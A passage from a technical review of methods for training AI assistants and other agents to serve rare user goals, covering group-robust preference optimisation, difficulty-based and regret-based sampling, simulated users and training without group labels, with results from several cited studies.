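Group weights alone hardly changed worst-group accuracy, and the differences were well within the variation between runs. On Qwen, prompt-level training alone reached 80.4%, so it accounts for most of TPO's gain. The full method also raised worst-group accuracy on two larger models, from 74.5% to 78.5% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 80.7% to 86.9% on LLaMA-3.2-3B.

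A group with 3% of the data is closer to a rare goal than any of the five countries, so this result would count more heavily against group weights if the setup hadn't limited them. Ordinary balancing gives the six groups equal weight, which would mean moving 32% of the total weight, but the highest cap that Jian and Yang tried allowed only 20%. They also chose their method's settings by average accuracy on data with the original lopsided shares, a practice that lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues.

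The groups in the test differ in their text, but the same mixture of anger and fear decides the preferred completion in all of them, so the test also doesn't involve people who want different things. In a separate test, Jian and Yang changed the mixture to 80% anger and 20% fear after training. TPO raised worst-group accuracy from 78.2% to 82.3% on the smaller Qwen model and left it unchanged on LLaMA-3.2-1B. However, the new mixture applied to every group, so this is a change in what everyone wants. Ordinary DPO lost only 2 to 4 points of average accuracy under the new mixture, which suggests that the two mixtures usually favored the same completions.

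They prove an upper bound on the error in the learned parameters for log-linear policies. The bound shrinks roughly with the inverse fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes about 16 times as many examples from that group. Weights can make better use of existing examples, but a group with only a few dozen comparisons remains hard to learn from.

### Groups defined by difficulty

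In reinforcement learning, a developer can form groups from the model's own successes and failures. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues did this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), using about 14,100 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "group" means several attempts at the same problem. An attempt's *advantage* is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average for that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

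Panaganti and colleagues grouped problems by difficulty, using a running record of how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds. The training program sorts the problems into ten bins by this success rate and moves a problem to another bin as the model improves. The researchers then tested two ways of using the bins.

*Prompt-GDRO* multiplies the advantages in each bin by a weight that rises exponentially with the bin's recent loss. It uses the mean loss per problem, so a bin can't gain weight simply by containing many problems.

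*Rollout-GDRO* instead varies the number of attempts per problem while keeping the average at four. More attempts give a less noisy estimate of how to change the model, and the total noise is lowest when each bin's number of attempts per problem is proportional to the square root of its variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 9 and 1, the best split is six attempts for the first and two for the second, which reduces the total noise by 20% compared with four each.

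The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded on test problems, in percent, at each run's best point in training:

| Model | Standard GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These are average results. The evidence on the worst group comes from a smaller experiment on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Prompt-GDRO raised the worst group's success rate on a single attempt from 33.9% to 39.6%, while a simpler form of group DRO reached 37.7%.

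A mathematics problem has the same answer whoever asks it, so all of these gains concern difficulty. They are still relevant to rare goals that are hard to carry out or that an assistant has practised too little. An assistant could sort its tasks by success rate in the same way, without anyone labelling the users, if the training program can check whether each attempt gave the user what they wanted.

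The method doesn't help when the assistant always fails. If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, every advantage is 0, and it stays 0 even when multiplied by 15, the highest weight that Panaganti and colleagues allowed. Early in training, their weights favored problems with a higher success rate than typical. This keeps training from concentrating too much on problems the model can't solve, a known weakness of worst-case training. But an agent that has always bought resident tickets will learn nothing from a simulated visitor, however much weight the visitor gets.

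Extra attempts can help when success is unlikely but possible. If the agent buys the visitor ticket in one attempt out of twenty, the chance of at least one success is 19% with four attempts and 46% with twelve. A success gives the agent something to learn from, although it still needs a clue or a question to tell visitors from residents. Scoring the attempts also requires knowing which ticket each user wanted. That is difficult with real users, but easy with simulated ones, because the developer chooses their goals.

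## Choosing which goals an assistant practises on

A developer who trains an assistant with simulated users decides what those users want and how often each goal comes up. Setting these frequencies is another form of resampling. For the bird classifiers, extra draws of waterbirds on land could only repeat the same 56 photographs, but a simulator can send the ticket agent a new visitor every time, with a different date, party and way of asking. When an assistant serves a rare goal badly because it has seldom tried, the obvious remedy is more practice. The developer still has to decide how much more, and too much practice on a rare goal also causes problems.

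### Five ways to set the mix

Let $p_i$ be goal $i$'s share of what real users want, and $q_i$ its share of practice. The simplest choice is the *natural frequency*, $q_i = p_i$. *Uniform* sampling gives every goal the same share. *Inverse-frequency* sampling makes $q_i$ proportional to $1/p_i$, so the rarest goal comes up most often. (The inverse-frequency weights that researchers use for classifiers are milder, because they multiply the natural frequency and so only make the groups equal.) *Temperature sampling* lies between natural and uniform:

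$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature $\tau$ of 1 gives the natural frequency, and the mix approaches uniform as $\tau$ grows. With three goals, the shares of practice are:

| | Common goal | Less common goal | Rare goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| Temperature 5 | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
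| Inverse frequency | 1% | 10% | 89% |

In *regret-based* sampling, the training program estimates the assistant's current regret on each goal and picks goals where regret is high, regardless of how common they are. The mix of goals therefore changes as the assistant improves.

### Rare goals that nobody could achieve

Some goals are rare because they are impossible. A few people will ask for aquarium tickets on a day when the aquarium is closed. If that were the 1% goal in the table, inverse-frequency sampling would make it 89% of practice, and the agent would learn very little about buying tickets.

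Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, mention sampling in proportion to rarity as one existing approach and propose a different one, AdaGoal, which picks goals of intermediate difficulty. Their agent explores an unfamiliar environment and learns to reach any place in it on request. For each goal $g$, the program keeps an optimistic estimate $D(g)$ of the number of steps needed to get there, and an upper bound $E(g)$ on the error in that estimate. Before each attempt it picks

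$$g = \arg\max_{g} E(g) \qquad \text{subject to } D(g) \le L,$$

where $L$ is the longest trip of interest. If the agent can reach a place reliably, the error is small. The error is also small if the program is confident that the place is too far away, so both kinds of goal drop out of practice. In a small two-room world where the agent had only a 0.1% chance of getting into the second room from its starting point, AdaGoal learned to skip that room and concentrated on the far end of the first.

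Tarbouriech and colleagues also compared an approximate version of their adaptive method with uniform sampling, on a simulated robot arm that pushes or lifts objects to chosen positions. The adaptive method learned better, especially when the practice goals covered an area five or ten times as wide as the test area, which put many of them out of reach. Uniform sampling gives impossible goals the same share of practice as any others. Inverse-frequency sampling gives rare goals more, so it should waste even more effort when the impossible goals are also rare, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

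### Temperature sampling for robots

Temperature sampling is less extreme, and Patil, Belt and colleagues (2025), in *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets*, tested it on robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. They raise the temperature during training, from 1 at the start to 5 at the end:

$$\tau(t) = 1 + (5 - 1)\,\frac{1 - \cos(\pi t)}{2},$$

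where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The robot therefore sees the natural mix first and something closer to a uniform mix later on.

In one experiment they fine-tuned UniVLA, a robot model that had already learned from videos of people and from other robots, on four sets of simulated tasks. One set supplied half of the demonstrations. These are the success rates in percent:

| | Spatial tasks (50% of data) | New goals (15%) | New objects (15%) | Long tasks (20%) | Overall |
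|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 90 | 74 | 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Fixed temperature of 5 | 96 | 63 | 80 | 68 | 77 |
| Rising temperature | 96 | 86 | 84 | 73 | 85 |

The fixed temperature barely improved overall performance, because the robot got better at some tasks and worse at others. Raising the temperature gradually helped on every set. Patil and colleagues suggest that the model first learns general skills from the common tasks and then the details of the rare ones. However, they don't report how much the results varied between runs, and a set with 15% of the data is not very rare.

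In another experiment, they used a much more lopsided collection, with 60 times as many demonstrations of each pick-and-place task as of each other task. They also tried the schedule in reverse. A rising temperature gave 31% success on the rare tasks and 12% on the common ones, while a falling temperature gave 24% and 17%. The tasks that come up more often late in training seem to benefit, which makes sense if a model forgets what it hasn't practised recently. The robot was better at the rare tasks than at the common ones under both schedules, so the common tasks were probably harder.

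Patil and colleagues compared their method with ReMix, a form of group DRO for robot data that trains two extra models to set the weights before the main training starts. ReMix did not converge on a simple test problem, which they attribute to its sensitivity to settings and its rapidly changing weights. A high fixed temperature beat the rising schedule on that problem, so the best schedule depends on the task. The rising temperature again did best on a physical robot arm, but they made only ten attempts per task.

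These robots receive a written description of each task, so the results show how skilfully they carry out tasks but not whether they can work out what somebody wants. The method also requires a developer to divide the data into tasks and count them beforehand.

### Practising where regret is high

Regret-based sampling doesn't need those counts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied it in mazes where a mouse has to find cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. This is a *proxy goal*, which calls for the same behavior as the true goal in most but not all training situations.

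Call a situation *distinguishing* if a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can lose more than $C$ of the true reward there. Suppose distinguishing situations make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of what the agent meets after deployment. Let $V(\pi; \Lambda)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$ when situations come from a distribution $\Lambda$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first theorem says that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ with

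$$V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

The first inequality is the familiar point that neglecting a rare goal barely lowers the average. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. After deployment, this policy loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of situations. If 1% of the mazes in training and all of the mazes after deployment are distinguishing, and $C$ is 0.8, the policy is within 0.01 of the best in training and more than 0.8 below the best after deployment.

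The second theorem concerns *minimax regret training*, which minimises regret on the situations where it is largest. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, then

$$V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

for every mix of the same situations. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy does as well as possible in every maze, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, and so in any mix of mazes. The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in this guarantee at all. If the search for the worst situation falls short by $\eta$, the guarantee weakens only to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

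The training program must be able to produce distinguishing situations, and the reward in them must be correct, but nobody has to know which situations these are or what the proxy goal is. The requirement for correct reward is hard to meet for an assistant, because someone has to judge whether a person with an unusual goal got what they wanted.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three small grid worlds, with rare situations making up from 0.00001 to 0.1 of training, and tested them on the rare situations. The last column shows roughly how common these had to be before training at natural frequency produced the right behavior:

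| World | Usual situation | Rare situation | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the last world, each key opens one chest, and agents from the usual situation kept collecting keys that they had no use for.

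They compared this with two regret-based methods. *Prioritized level replay* draws mazes from the natural mix, estimates the agent's regret on each one, and keeps those with the highest regret for practice. *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to the mazes it has kept. In the corner world, both methods worked when only 1% of mazes were distinguishing. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret, which a program can calculate in such simple worlds, it held up in all three worlds at every share they tested, down to one maze in 100,000. (Neither method can select a situation that never appears, unless the random changes happen to create it.)

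Usually nobody knows the exact regret. The practical estimate was the highest score that any attempt had reached in a maze, minus the agent's current average there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than natural-frequency training in the world of keys and chests. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a maze but has never opened more than one, and now opens one every time. The true regret is two chests, but the estimate is 0, so the program moves on to other mazes. For the same reason, it could move on from a rare goal that an assistant has never served well. This is the main practical weakness of regret-based sampling, and it is worst for goals that an assistant is unlikely to achieve by accident.

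Choosing situations by regret still has its advantage over choosing those with the lowest scores. In some of the mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the regret-based methods quickly dropped those mazes.

### When the assistant can't see the goal

The mouse sees where the cheese is, but an assistant often can't see what the person wants. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to policies that see only part of the situation. Some regret then remains whatever the policy does, and the guarantee becomes

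$$V(\pi; \Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda) - \varepsilon - g(\Lambda),$$

where the maximum covers only policies with the same limited view. The extra term $g(\Lambda)$ is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret under $\Lambda$.

In the ticket example, the best worst-case regret without questions is 0.5, from a coin flip, and the best average regret is 0.1, from always buying the resident ticket. So $g$ is 0.4, and the theorem guarantees an average of only $0.9 - 0.4 - \varepsilon$, or about 0.5, which is what the coin flip gets.

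Regret that nobody can remove also interferes with the rest of training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with a T-shaped maze where the agent must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. It scores 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, so a coin flip averages 0 and leaves a regret of 1. The agent also trains on ordinary mazes, which it could learn to solve, but it can score at most 0.9 on these, so its regret there is at most 0.9. A program that always picks the mazes with the highest regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and never get to the others.

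The same could happen to the ticket agent. Suppose some people clearly ask for a wheelchair space, and the agent fails them 40% of the time because it has had too little practice with the booking form. Its regret on that goal is 0.4, which more practice would reduce. But unclear ticket requests have a regret of 0.5, so pure minimax regret training would have the agent practise those instead.

Beukman and colleagues propose training in stages. The program first finds a policy that minimises the worst regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in any course of events that could occur in the situations where regret is highest, and minimises the worst regret on the situations that remain. It repeats this until it has covered every situation. They prove that each stage keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the highest regret among the remaining situations. In tests with a lot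 of unavoidable regret, their algorithm kept learning after the standard method had stalled. They acknowledge that covering every situation is infeasible in practice, so a developer would have to stop after some number of stages.

A simpler remedy is often to let the assistant ask questions during training. If the ticket agent can ask a question that subtracts 0.1 from its score, its regret on unclear requests falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The wheelchair bookings, which were never unclear, then have the highest regret and get the practice they need.

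### How practice changes what an assistant believes

Practising on a different mix of goals also changes the assistant's prior, because the assistant learns from practice how common each goal is. Suppose that 10 of every 100 real users need a visitor ticket and 90 need a resident ticket, and that 60% of the visitors and 20% of the residents mention a hotel. That is 6 visitors and 18 residents, so a user who mentions a hotel has a 25% chance of needing a visitor ticket. An assistant that practised on equal numbers of visitors and residents would estimate 75%, because in practice 60 visitors would have mentioned a hotel for every 20 residents who did.

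The developer can correct this if the two mixes are known. With $p$ as the rare goal's true share and $q$ as its share of practice,

$$\text{true odds} = \text{practice odds} \times \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)} = 3 \times \frac{0.1/0.9}{0.5/0.5} = \frac{1}{3},$$

and odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. With more than two goals, the program multiplies the belief in each goal by $p_i/q_i$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The correction assumes that people with a given goal behave the same way in practice and in reality.

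A developer who wants to protect visitors might be happy for the distorted prior to make the assistant lean towards them, as equal weights on the two groups would. But the distortion also affects when the assistant asks questions. When the evidence makes the two tickets equally likely, an assistant with the distorted prior is 90% sure that the person needs a visitor ticket. If a question subtracts 0.2 from the score, it will buy the visitor ticket without asking, although asking would raise the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8.

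Another way to remove the distortion is to multiply the loss from each practice session by $p_i/q_i$, which is 0.2 for visitors and 1.8 for residents here. This restores the natural objective, so the rare goal again counts for as little as it did before. The assistant still practises with visitors regularly, which makes each training step less erratic.

It is probably better to train the two skills separately. A developer could use a mix with plenty of rare goals to train the assistant to carry out known goals, and use either the natural mix or the odds correction to train it to infer goals. The correction takes more bookkeeping with regret-based sampling, because $q_i$ keeps changing and the program has to record it. It also needs a reasonable estimate of $p_i$, which is hard to get for goals that appear once in several thousand requests.

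### AssistanceZero and its houses

In the Minecraft building game from Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, an assistant can learn to infer goals in simulation. At the start of each game, the program picks a random house from a collection that participants in an earlier study had built freely. Only the human player sees the blueprint. Both players can place and break blocks, and they share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some houses out of training for testing.

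An assistant trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position of the finished house and what the human will do next. A search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

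These are the results over 1,000 games with unseen houses and a simulated human. For PPO, the table shows the best of several versions:

| | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house several times, with different assistants and alone, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate such a helper. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

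This is strong evidence that an assistant can learn to infer goals it has never seen. It is weaker evidence about rare goals, because Laidlaw and colleagues average their results over the test houses and don't report success separately for common and unusual designs. A block that is correct with probability $b$ has an expected immediate reward of $b - (1 - b) = 2b - 1$, so it is worth placing when $b$ is above one half. This suggests that if 90% of similar houses have a pitched roof, the assistant will tend to start one. A person who wants a flat roof then has to break some blocks before the assistant stops, which is a minor nuisance in Minecraft.

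The game also shows that counting whole goals can be the wrong way to define rarity. Practically every house is unique, so temperature sampling over whole houses would change nothing. Features such as a flat roof or a round tower can be common or rare, so a developer would have to group houses by feature and then have the assistant practise the rare groups more often. Most requests to an assistant are also new combinations of wishes that are usually familiar individually.

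Laidlaw and colleagues also noticed that the goal predictions tended to fit the most recent houses too closely. They added a penalty for moving away from the predictions the network first made for each game. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25.2% to 18.1%, although the margins of error overlap. The network would be especially likely to forget rare features, because more games pass before they come up again.

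### Whether simulated people act like real ones

All of this training depends on the simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight versions and compared them with recordings of real players. Three of them illustrate the range (in the first column, lower is better):

| | Error in predicting people's actions when alone | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by PPO to build well | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
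| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The first version builds far too fast, and its actions look nothing like a person's. The second predicts individual actions well, but its small errors add up and it falls behind. The third adds a search for good moves to the second and builds at close to the human pace. Assistants trained with versions of the third kind were the best overall, and those trained with the reward-driven players were the worst. Realistic simulated users therefore seem to matter a good deal for training assistants.

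But the recordings came from 18 games by five people. That was enough to reproduce the average pace of building, but not to show how people with different habits or unusual designs would behave. The assistant infers goals from how people with each goal tend to act, so if the simulation gets this wrong for a rare goal, practising that goal more often reinforces the mistake.

A simulated user built from typical people might pursue the rare goal but otherwise act like everyone else. In the ticket example, real visitors mention a hotel 60% of the time and residents 20%. If simulated visitors also mention one only 20% of the time, the remark doesn't help distinguish visitors from residents in training, so the assistant learns to ignore it.

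Or the simulated user might be too explicit. Suppose simulated visitors say where they live 95% of the time, because their instructions tell them they are visitors, while real visitors do so half the time. Residents never claim to be visitors. When a person doesn't say where they live, the true probability that they are a visitor falls from 10% to about 5%. An assistant that practised on the simulated users will estimate roughly 0.6%, so it will see hardly any reason to ask.

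Both problems could arise in the plan that Laidlaw and colleagues sketch for chatbots. A developer would collect descriptions of tasks people might want done, prompt a language model to play a person with one of those tasks, and have another language model judge whether the conversation achieved it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model that plays the person on real conversations, which should help with common goals, but real conversations contain few examples of rare ones. Jiang and colleagues found that models pick up preferences less often when those preferences go against a stereotype. Their finding concerns recognizing preferences rather than acting them out, but a model with that weakness may also drift towards typical behavior when it plays an unusual person.

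A developer could instead have a program search for simulated users whom the assistant serves badly. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, do something similar for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Their program trains new partners to maximise the agent's *cooperative regret*,

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{partner with its best teammate}) - V(\text{partner with the agent}),$$

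where $V$ is the team's score. The agent then practises with the new partners and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats.

Maximising regret alone tends to produce saboteurs, partners that cooperate with one particular teammate and ruin the game for anyone else. Wang and colleagues showed this in a small game where two players score by matching each other's choice, but either can end the game at a loss to both. In over a third of the possible positions, partners trained on plain regret were almost certain to end the game. ROTATE prevents this by measuring regret from every position that comes up in training and by adding a reward for *competence*, meaning that some teammate could still do well with the partner from that position. Partners trained with ROTATE almost never ended the game.

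ROTATE had the highest average score on five of six cooperation tasks, each tested with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners. An intermediate reward for competence worked best, so the most cooperative partners weren't the best ones to practise with. Wang and colleagues sampled uniformly from the partners they had generated, because always choosing the worst one could leave the agent stuck on regret it can't remove, as in the T-maze.

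These partners all want the same thing as the agent and differ only in how they go about it. A comparable safeguard for simulated users with different goals would be to keep only those an assistant could help if it knew their goal. This would remove users who contradict themselves or ask for the impossible, but it wouldn't make the rest realistic. To check whether they are realistic, the developer needs records of real people who have the goal. Even a few dozen requests from real visitors would show whether simulated visitors mention where they live far too often.

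## Methods for when no one has labelled the groups

A developer has to know which users are visitors to find even a few dozen of their requests, and records of real use seldom include that information. Group DRO and group-robust DPO need a group label for every training example.

Many goals are private. Someone may want recipes without alcohol and not want to say why. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) notes that online services often don't ask for sensitive information, and that developers may not know beforehand which groups need protection. Nobody can label a group, such as people buying a ticket for their carer, until somebody has thought of it. Groups also overlap. Twenty yes-or-no traits give more than a million combinations, most of which contain few users or none.

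Developers can try to protect groups no one has labelled. They can train on the examples with the highest loss, infer groups from the model's errors, or train the model to perform well across all distributions close to that of the training data.

### Training on the highest losses

Suppose a developer wants to protect every group that makes up at least 5% of 1,000 users. No group of 50 can have a higher average loss than the 50 users with the highest losses, so their average is an upper bound for every group of that size. The bound also holds for larger groups, because a group's average can't exceed the average of its 50 members with the highest losses. Reducing the average loss of the 50 worst-served users therefore lowers the bound for all these groups, including those nobody has thought of.

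For a share $\alpha$ of the data, the average of the highest losses is

$$T_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_\theta - \eta,\, 0)\big]\right\},$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the model's loss on one example. The best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the highest share from the rest. Examples below it drop out of training, and those above it count $1/\alpha$ times, or 20 times when $\alpha$ is 5%. The threshold moves as the model improves.

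Hashimoto and colleagues use a variant that squares the excess loss:

$$F_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_\theta - \eta,\, 0)^2\big]}\right\}, \qquad C = \sqrt{2\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2 + 1}.$$

Among the examples above the threshold, those with the largest losses now have the most influence. The objective is still an upper bound on the loss of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$.

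The bound is tight when everyone in a group has a similar loss, but it can be very loose otherwise. Suppose 50 people with a rare goal each have a loss of 1.5, while 50 people with the common goal have made unusually hard requests, each with a loss of 3. With $\alpha$ at 5%, simple tail training trains only on the hard requests. If the loss on those can't be reduced, the people with the rare goal never get any extra weight.

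### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with what happens when badly served users leave and developers retrain the model on those who stay. If group $g$ has $n_g^{(t)}$ users in round $t$ and a loss of $L_g$, then

$$n_g^{(t+1)} = n_g^{(t)}\,\nu(L_g) + b_g,$$

where $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_g$ is the number of new arrivals. Suppose 1,000 new people join each of two groups every round, and the share who leave equals the error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. The second group supplies half of the newcomers but only 17% of the training data.

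The process can start from a perfectly fair model. In one of their examples, a model has to choose a single number for everyone. Half the users want −1, half want 1, and the loss is the squared distance from what a user wanted. Average-case training chooses 0, which is equally far from both. But if the share of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, this balance is unstable. When one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the model moves towards it, more of the other group leave, and the model ends up serving only one group.

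In a simulated classification task, a single rule could have served two groups well. Average-case training still lost accuracy on one group after about 300 rounds in most runs, while accuracy stayed at about 80% with tail training.

They also ran an experiment with people. They trained simple autocomplete systems, which suggest a word based on the previous one, on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Then 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how each group of users would grow or shrink. For African-American English, tail training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

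This is encouraging evidence that a developer can help a small group without labels, although the workers were copying tweets that the researchers had assigned, and nobody actually left. The system could also learn to serve both groups because the previous word often hints at the dialect. Many requests contain no such hint, and when the words are the same for both goals, tail training can only move the model towards a compromise.

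### Inferring groups from errors

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses the loss to select examples once instead of continually. A developer trains a model normally, finds the examples on which its loss is high, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. *Environment inference* also starts from a normally trained model, but then looks for the way to divide the data into groups that makes the model's behavior least consistent between them.

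Both approaches make sense for the bird photographs. A model that relies on the background makes most of its errors on birds in unusual places, so its errors identify the rare groups fairly well. But the first model must stop training early, because once it has memorised every example, none will have a high loss.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, infer groups while an assistant trains by reinforcement learning. The assistant writes a response, a reward model scores it, and a small classifier assigns it to one of two groups. The classifier learns to make the groups' average rewards as different as possible, while the assistant learns to maximise

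$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the group averages. The assistant therefore gains by closing whatever gap the classifier finds. Their method also weakens the KL penalty for responses that probably belong to the worse group, which lets the assistant move further from its starting point where it is doing badly.

They compared this method with group DRO and a version of JTT, both using the inferred groups. Each cell shows, in percent, how often GPT-4 preferred the method's response to that of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and how often it preferred PPO's. The rest were ties.

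| | Prompts about harm | Prompts asking for help | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 31.0 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 13.6 | 25.9 / 22.8 |
| JTT, adapted | 32.1 / 20.1 | 23.4 / 10.6 | 27.9 / 23.2 |
| Group invariant learning | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| Group invariant learning, fixed KL penalty | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |

All of these methods beat PPO, so inferred groups can improve an assistant's responses overall. Much of the advantage comes from the adjustable penalty. The adapted JTT differs considerably from the original because it adds a small bonus for the worst group's reward to the average reward instead of training twice.

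The study has less bearing on people with rare goals. The inferred groups consist of responses with high and low rewards, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether they matched any real group of users. One reward model also scored every response. If that model has learned that everyone wants a resident ticket, buying one for a visitor earns a high reward, and the classifier puts the visitor in the well-served group. Inferring groups from rewards can reveal tasks the assistant performs badly, but not people whose wishes the reward model has missed. (MaxMin-RLHF addresses this by fitting a mixture of reward models.)

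### A reference model for each group

In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) looked for groups in what people said and how they rated the replies. They used 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the person seeking help regularly rated the supporter from 1 to 5. The model had to predict whether each rating was high (4 or 5) or low. They defined the majority as people who gave high ratings more than 60% of the time. The remaining 18.6% of conversations formed the minority.

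One method starts with two copies of a model. It assigns each user to the copy with the lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and then trains each copy further on the users assigned to it. These two steps are repeated. In a final reinforcement learning stage, the two copies serve as reference models. The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the copy that fits the current user, instead of pulling it towards the majority for everyone.

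The table shows the effect of splitting their best model in two, before the final stage. It gives F1 scores, which combine how many of the cases of a kind the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that kind (1 is perfect).

| | Minority, low ratings | Minority, high ratings | Majority, low ratings | Majority, high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
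| Two models | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The split greatly improved predictions of the minority's low ratings. But each copy also seems to have learned its group's usual rating, so a dissatisfied person in the majority became almost impossible to detect. An assistant that infers groups could make the same mistake with someone in a common group who wants something unusual.

The final stage produced smaller and less consistent gains. Separate reference models beat ordinary PPO for two of the three starting models and did slightly worse for the third, which was the one in the table. The grouping also relied partly on labels, because Fu and colleagues started from groups based on the ratings and then moved users between them in batches. In the best run, each group began with 20 batches, and the groups ended with 23 and 17.

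### Guarding against nearby distributions

A developer can also avoid naming or inferring groups at all. The idea is to choose a distance between distributions, draw a "ball" of radius $\rho$ around the training data $P_0$, and train for the worst distribution inside it:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{P:\, D(P, P_0) \le \rho} \ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big].$$

Whether this protects people with rare goals depends on the distance $D$ and the radius. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions for DPO.

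KLDPO measures distance by KL divergence. The worst distribution then keeps the recorded comparisons but changes their weights, with

$$\text{weight of comparison } i \ \propto\ \exp(\ell_i/\tau),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger ball. Take the earlier case in which 90 of 100 unlabelled annotators prefer answer A and 10 prefer B. Ordinary DPO settles on a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ for A. Solving for the point where KLDPO's weights and margin agree gives

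$$m = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau}\,\ln 9,$$

so the margin is 1.10 when $\tau = 1$ and 0.20 when $\tau = 0.1$. As $\tau$ approaches 0, so does the margin, which is the result of group-robust DPO without labels in the prompt.

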